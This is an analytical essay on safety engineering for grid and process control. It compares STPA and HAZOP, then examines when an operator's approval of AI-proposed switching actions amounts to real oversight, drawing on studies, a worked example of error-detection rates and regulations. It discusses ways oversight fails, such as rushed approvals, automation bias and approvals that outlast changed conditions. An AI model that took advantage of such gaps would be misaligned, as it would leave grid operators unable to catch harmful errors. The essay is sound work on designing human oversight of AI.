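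Leveson recounts that an experienced HAZOP team analysed the system before it went into operation and produced 436 actions, mostly concerning things like interlocks, alarms and procedures. But the team missed the need for a seal-gas supply valve to shut off when another unit, the methanator, tripped. The omission contributed to a hydrogen fire after the plant began operating.

A separate team of qualified analysts then applied STPA, using only information from before the plant started up and without knowing about the fire. The team was less than half the size of the HAZOP team, spent less than half the time and knew the system less well. Both teams found physical problems such as blocked valves, but only the STPA team anticipated the causes of the fire and the corrections the plant later made. STPA also revealed missing or unsafe logic in the automatic controllers, missing feedback, conflicting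 commands from different controllers and untested assumptions about what operators would do.

This is good evidence that STPA can find a serious flaw that competent people using HAZOP missed, but much weaker evidence that STPA is better in general. The researchers studied one system, and they applied STPA to it after an incident that HAZOP was already known to have missed. If HAZOP had caught the valve problem, there might have been no fire to study. The comparison therefore could not show how often each method misses something. Leveson also does not say whether HAZOP found anything important that STPA missed.

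The researchers were not neutral either, since MIT lists Thomas as co-author, with Leveson, of the *STPA Handbook* (2018). This does not invalidate a blind test, but an independent group should repeat it on plants chosen without regard to what HAZOP had missed. Leveson says that scientific comparisons in the process industry are only beginning, and that many published ones are unfair to STPA because they use inexperienced analysts.

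### Leveson's claim about AI

In the 2026 paper, Leveson observes that operators now mostly supervise automation, which takes more problem-solving than following a procedure and calls for better design and more training. She adds that AI in process control "will exacerbate all of these problems" but gives no argument or example, so the claim is little more than an expert's prediction.

Leveson's framework suggests why an operator might find it harder to notice that an AI is acting on a wrong model of the plant. Engineers can often look up the variables that conventional software uses as its process model, but it may be difficult to discover how a neural network represents the plant's state.

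A 2016 MIT report by Thomas and Megan France gives some indirect support. They applied STPA to four designs for an automated parking system and found 50% more unsafe control actions to prevent in the highly automated designs. More automation reduced the effect of some driver errors but introduced new driver errors and possible errors by the automation. But this count does not measure how likely or harmful each action is, so the more automated designs were not necessarily more dangerous.

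### Objections to the control view

Researchers in resilience engineering argue that systems stay safe largely because people adapt to conditions that designers did not foresee. Erik Hollnagel, a leading figure in the field, calls for "Safety-II", which studies how everyday work goes right as well as how it goes wrong. On this view, Leveson relies too much on constraints and underestimates how much people contribute to safety.

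In *Safety-III*, Leveson replies that people can adapt only if the design lets them. They must be able to detect a problem, get accurate information in time to use it, and intervene. In 2011, a tsunami flooded electrical equipment in the basement of the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, and highly trained operators lost both their readings and the power they needed to act. Leveson concedes that designers cannot provide for everything, so resilience will always have limits.

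She also argues that people who skip a step without harm can wrongly conclude that skipping it is safe. Moerdijk supports this, since the operators had learned from earlier unstable restarts to expect alarms. But it also supports Hollnagel's case for studying ordinary work. Anyone who had studied those successful restarts would have seen operators working outside the limits with alarms sounding, and could have questioned it before the explosion. Leveson is persuasive about what people need to adapt, but too dismissive of studying ordinary work.

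In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that serious accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in complex ways and affect one another quickly. He also argued that extra safety devices can make matters worse by adding complexity. The device that trapped the gas at Moerdijk is a good example of a safety device making matters worse. In *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2009), Leveson, Dulac and colleagues argue that the debate over whether such accidents are inevitable uses ambiguous concepts and confuses reliability with safety. Their criticism does not answer Perrow's point about added devices.

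Leveson has a better answer in *Safety-III*, where her first priority is to design out the hazard. Hospitals, for example, can use tubes that cannot fit the wrong connector, which removes a hazard without adding an alarm or another controller. When engineers have to add a control instead, Perrow's warning still applies, and they need to analyse the new control along with everything it affects.

Finally, a company may mistake a completed analysis for a safe system. Leveson shares this concern and cites the official review of the 2006 crash of a British Nimrod military aircraft in Afghanistan, which found that the safety work had concentrated on showing that the aircraft was safe when it should have looked for dangerous features. STPA could also become a paperwork exercise, especially if a company commissions it after the design is finished and changes are expensive.

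Leveson recommends beginning the analysis before there is a detailed design, recording the assumptions on which safety depends, and checking during operation that they still hold. At Moerdijk, a check for changes in the catalyst could have prompted new tests. But a written requirement is not enough. Shell's safety report from 2000 said that experienced operators had to carry out startups, yet in 2014 the company assigned two people to a startup they had never done.

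## When a grid operator's approval of an AI's actions counts as oversight

A utility can require an operator to approve everything an AI proposes, as Shell's safety report required experienced operators for startups. Whether the approval catches errors depends on the conditions under which the operator gives it.

### Advice and action in today's control rooms

The AI tools that grid companies have described publicly mostly give advice. One of the first in a transmission control room was GridOptions, at TenneT, which runs the high-voltage grid in the Netherlands and large parts of Germany. Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos (2026), in *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support*, explain that it recommends ways to prevent congestion, or overloaded lines, up to 24 hours ahead. The software searches for several good plans that differ from one another and shows evidence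 for and against each. The operator then decides. ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, describes a similar role for machine learning in *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), with recommendations that help control room operators decide faster at critical moments.

Other software acts without approval. *Being in Control* (Svensson, 2025), a thesis on Swedish and other Nordic control rooms, reports that operators used to call up one kind of reserve power for balancing the grid mostly by telephone, but a new system can activate it automatically. Removing the approval step this way doesn't require AI, and an AI in the same position would have a human on the loop at most.

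### What studies of grid operators have found

Svensson, Borell and Osvalder (2026), in *Operator perspectives and attitudes to evolving tasks and tools*, surveyed 15 Nordic grid operators. The operators regarded automation as essential on an increasingly volatile grid, but they worried about its reliability, the stress it might cause and the skills it would demand. In Svensson's thesis, which appears to use the same questionnaire, 80% expected more automated tools to make their work more efficient and 60% were optimistic about them, but 60% were dissatisfied with the tools they already had. With 15 respondents, one person's answer changes each figure by nearly seven percentage points.

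In the written comments, one operator complained that the alarm system gives many events the same priority, which makes it hard to know what to react to. Another asked whether operators would "keep the manual fallback procedures fresh". A third said that staff double-check everything and would rather calculate once and trust the process. The wish is understandable, but the double checks may be catching errors.

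At TenneT, Koster and colleagues held two sessions in which operators reasoned aloud about their decisions. The operators had plenty of time a day ahead, when forecasts were uncertain, and very little in real time, when the problem was clear. The researchers designed a different way of working with AI for each timescale. After a sudden line outage, for example, the operator would restrict the AI's search to one region, set a five-minute limit, and choose a plan from the results. Hours ahead, the operator would have time to go back and forth with the AI and prepare several plans.

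This is very little evidence. The survey recorded attitudes and the TenneT sessions gathered material for a design, so neither could show how often a grid operator catches a wrong recommendation. Koster and colleagues, two of the three of whom work at TenneT, say that showing evidence for and against each option reduces both over-reliance and under-reliance. They present this as a feature of the design and did not measure it.

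Other publications are mostly about how AI might be used in future. A report led by the US government's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) described machine learning as a future "trusted partner" for utility operators (PNNL, 2024). CIGRE, an international association of power-system engineers, warns that reducing human oversight can leave people understanding less about how AI-driven outcomes affect operations. The warning is plausible, but it is based more on experience in other industries than on measurements in grid control rooms.

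### Five tests for an approval

Research on older automation suggests five tests for whether an approval is meaningful.

The operator must have enough time to check an action before it takes effect. This follows from Bainbridge's recommendation that when people have to check a computer's decisions, the computer should make them at a rate people can follow.

The operator also needs information that does not come from the AI. Leveson's account of process models explains why, and the clearest case is the Therac-25 operator, whose only reading wrongly showed an underdose. In the outage design by Koster and colleagues, the AI detects the problem, signals its urgency and presents the trade-offs, so an operator with no other source would not meet this requirement. Separate contingency analysis software would help, although two programs that use the same faulty meter can produce the same wrong answer.

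The test of practised skill comes from Bainbridge too. Casner's study of airline pilots suggests that the skills to practise are mainly mental.

An operator's authority to refuse an AI's action matters only if refusing is safe. Baum and Laux make the point about authority. Bainbridge makes the point about safety, which applies here because a grid, unlike many plants, has to keep running while people deal with a fault. An operator who rejects the AI's plan for an overloaded line therefore needs another plan, or conventional software that can produce one.

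Finally, someone has to measure how many errors the operator catches. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi proposed doing this by planting known errors. Without this measurement, a company could satisfy all the other tests on paper and still have operators who miss most mistakes.

Philosophers and computer scientists have reached a similar list using a different approach. Sterz and colleagues (2024) argue that an overseer is effective if and only if they are able to intervene (causal power), know enough to recognise and reduce risks (epistemic access), are in control of their own conduct (self-control) and are motivated to do the job properly (fitting intentions). *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) summarises these conditions.

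Authority and a safe fallback belong under causal power, while independent information belongs under epistemic access. Time and skill contribute to both. The five tests have no direct counterpart to self-control or fitting intentions, and this matters because a dispatcher at the end of a night shift may be too tired to use good information, and one whose manager complains about delays has a reason to approve quickly. Measured detection is evidence that the conditions for effectiveness hold, rather than a condition itself. It would also reveal tiredness or poor motivation if the employer measured it at the right times.

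There is no agreed standard for when an operator's approval counts as oversight. Gaube, Langer and colleagues write in *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) that the field lacks a common understanding of what human oversight is, and they propose a framework to provide one. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, and eight other agencies note in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) that international AI standards mostly concern office-type IT systems, not the systems that control physical equipment.

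### A worked example

Suppose an AI proposes 120 switching actions in a 12-hour shift, and a proper check takes three minutes. Checking them all would take six hours, half the shift. The proposals are unlikely to arrive evenly. If a storm brought 30 in one hour, checking them would take 90 minutes, so the operator would have to hurry or let the queue grow.

If 1% of the 120 proposals in a shift are wrong, the operator sees 1.2 errors per shift on average. An operator who detects 30% of them lets 0.84 through per shift, and one who detects 80% lets 0.24 through. Over a year of 180 shifts, the difference is 108 errors, but it would be hard to see in the approval records. Over ten shifts and 1,200 proposals, the better operator would reject only about six more wrong proposals.

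| Proposals that are wrong | Errors in 180 shifts | Errors let through at 30% detection | Errors let through at 80% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 216 | 151 | 43 |
| 0.01% | 2.2 | 1.5 | 0.4 |

The more reliable an AI is, the harder it is to assess the operator who oversees it. If an operator reviews 21,600 proposals a year and 0.01% are wrong, the operator sees about two errors a year and would need 23 years to see 50. The employer therefore has to plant errors on a simulator to get a useful measure of how many the operator catches. Even then, if an operator caught 40 of 50, the true detection rate could plausibly be from about 67% to 89%. The rate would probably be lower in ordinary work, where errors are much rarer.

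Faas and colleagues saw how people respond to this sort of workload when they asked four groups of three to oversee an AI that graded exams. Participants had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or less than 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every test and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about approaches that focused on borderline cases or the AI's known weaknesses.

A utility could have conventional software check routine proposals and send the operator only those with serious consequences. If 20 proposals remained, the operator would need an hour to check them. The utility would then depend on the software to sort proposals correctly, so someone would have to review a sample of those the operator never saw.

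### Four ways an approval can be unsafe

In Leveson's terms the approval is itself a control action, so an analyst can apply STPA's four kinds of unsafe control action to it. For a dispatcher and a switching AI, they might look like this:

- The dispatcher approves a harmful action, such as opening a line when its power will overload the line beside it.
- The dispatcher rejects or overlooks an action that the grid needs, and an overload continues.
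- The dispatcher approves a plan too late, after another line has tripped and made the AI's calculation obsolete, or approves the steps in the wrong order.
- The dispatcher gives the AI permission to adjust a group of substations for the afternoon, and the permission remains in force after the weather changes. Withdrawing it too soon could also be dangerous if the AI were halfway through a switching sequence.

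Planted errors test only whether operators approve harmful actions, so an operator who rejected everything would get a perfect score. Employers would also have to time the approvals and count how many good proposals operators turn down. Engineering can solve some of the other problems. For example, an approval could expire when the grid changes, and the software could block any sequence that it might have to stop while the grid is in an unsafe state.

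### Approval, veto or fixed limits

Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, match forms of oversight to tasks in critical infrastructure. They accept full automation, within predefined safety constraints, for routine, low-risk work and for work too fast for people, such as balancing load within milliseconds. They recommend human supervision with a veto for steady operation, and human approval in advance for restoring service or reconfiguring the network. In a crisis, they recommend that people set the AI's goals and limits.

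This is a sensible starting point, but the time available to approve the same task can vary widely. Reconfiguring a grid to relieve congestion expected tomorrow leaves hours for approval. After an unexpected line loss, North American operators have up to 30 minutes to make the system secure again, which is enough for several three-minute checks but not for 30. Once lines begin tripping one after another, approval may come too late to help.

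If the operator is inattentive, an AI that needs approval does not act, while an AI subject only to a veto goes ahead. Approval therefore suits actions that are hard to reverse and can wait. A veto suits actions where delay is the greater danger, provided the operator gets some warning. If the AI announces a switching action and then waits five minutes, the operator has a chance to stop it. If it acts at once, the operator can only try to undo the result.

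Fixed limits work at any speed and do not depend on anyone's attention. A utility might forbid the AI to open more than one major line in a region within ten minutes, or to take any action that separate software predicts would leave the grid unable to survive the next failure. The people who set such limits can take days and consult colleagues, but they have to foresee what could go wrong, including combinations of actions that are each harmless alone. One interviewee in Svensson's thesis expected automation to move important decisions to an earlier stage, such as choosing the data that go into the calculations. If so, oversight has to cover that stage too, because an operator working in real time would see only the consequences.

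A utility can combine limits, approval and vetoes. Limits could block the worst actions, whether fast or slow. Operators could then be required to approve the serious, slower actions that remain, and could veto any others.

### Can a human check make results worse?

The argument so far depends on a competent person improving the result, which may not always happen. In a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone found that people and AI together did better on average than people alone, but worse than the better of the two alone. The losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks. When the AI alone outperformed people alone, adding a person tended to make the results worse.

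The worked example shows how this could happen on a grid. Suppose the operator detects 80% of wrong proposals but mistakenly rejects 1% of good ones. If 1% of the AI's proposals are wrong, the operator catches 0.96 errors and blocks about 1.2 good proposals per shift. If only 0.01% are wrong, the operator still blocks about 1.2 good proposals per shift but catches an error only about once in 100 shifts, which works out to 125 mistaken rejections for every error caught.

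Gaube and colleagues accept that overseers can introduce errors and that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control. But they distinguish several things that oversight might achieve. A person might take over when the AI fails, detect its errors, or reach what they call synergy, where the person and the AI together outperform either alone. Vaccaro and colleagues found that synergy is uncommon in decision tasks. Error detection could still be worthwhile, because a grid company may reasonably accept many small delays to prevent one blackout.

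That defence works only if the average error caught would do much more harm than the average mistaken rejection, at least 125 times as much with the figures above. A switching error that could start a cascade may well pass that threshold, but an error in a minor voltage adjustment probably would not. The objection is therefore a good reason not to require approval for every action, but a much weaker reason not to require it for the most dangerous ones. It also makes testing operators more important, because without tests a company cannot know whether their reviews prevent more harm than they cause.

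### What the rules require

NERC, the North American standards body, took the view in a 2024 white paper on AI in real-time grid operations (summarised by the American Public Power Association) that operators should have the final say. That would give operators authority, but it does not address whether they have the time or information to use it, and the white paper is not a binding reliability standard. NERC's latest proposals to the federal regulator, in November 2026, concern the demand that data centres place on the grid (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*) rather than AI in control rooms.

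The voluntary guidance that CISA and its partners published in December 2025 comes closer to the five tests. The agencies advise owners to limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop, and warn that problems can escalate before operators notice them. They recommend that staff keep up their manual skills and check AI outputs against other sources, such as voltage readings, and that owners set thresholds at which control returns to non-AI systems. They also say that large language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions. The agencies want owners to know how often the AI gives false positives and false negatives, but they do not propose a similar measurement for the people checking it.

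Sharma and Pursiainen explain that the European Union's AI Act, which is binding law, treats AI as high-risk when it serves as a safety component in the supply of electricity. Such a system may run fully automatically, but its design must allow people to oversee it. Where relevant, it must have built-in limits that it cannot override. Its overseers must have the necessary competence, training and authority. A tool that only advises operators might fall outside the definition of a safety component, even if they nearly always follow its advice.

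Article 14, which sets out the oversight duties, also requires that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias. Awareness seems unlikely to be enough, since Parasuraman and Manzey found that training and instructions do not prevent the bias. The article sets no minimum rate of error detection. The Act originally required these duties to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027.

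California's SB 833 would have required staff to monitor AI systems in critical infrastructure in real time and approve proposed actions before the AI carried them out, according to BillTrack50's *CA SB833* (2025). The bill applied to state agencies, and the state Senate passed it 37–0, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 833* (2025). CalMatters' *SB 833* (2025) reports that an Assembly committee held the bill back on 13 August 2026.

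Its sponsor, Senator Jerry McNerney, had already introduced another bill, SB 1011, in February 2026. *California lawmaker is trying again on AI in infrastructure* (DiFeliciantonio, 2026) reports that the bill would require a human in the loop for high-risk AI decisions when utilities use AI in electricity or gas infrastructure. Requiring approval only for high-risk decisions is better than requiring it for every decision, because it leaves operators more time for each check. But a utility could give one operator more high-risk proposals than they can examine, unless the rules also limit the number per shift or require proof that the operator catches errors.
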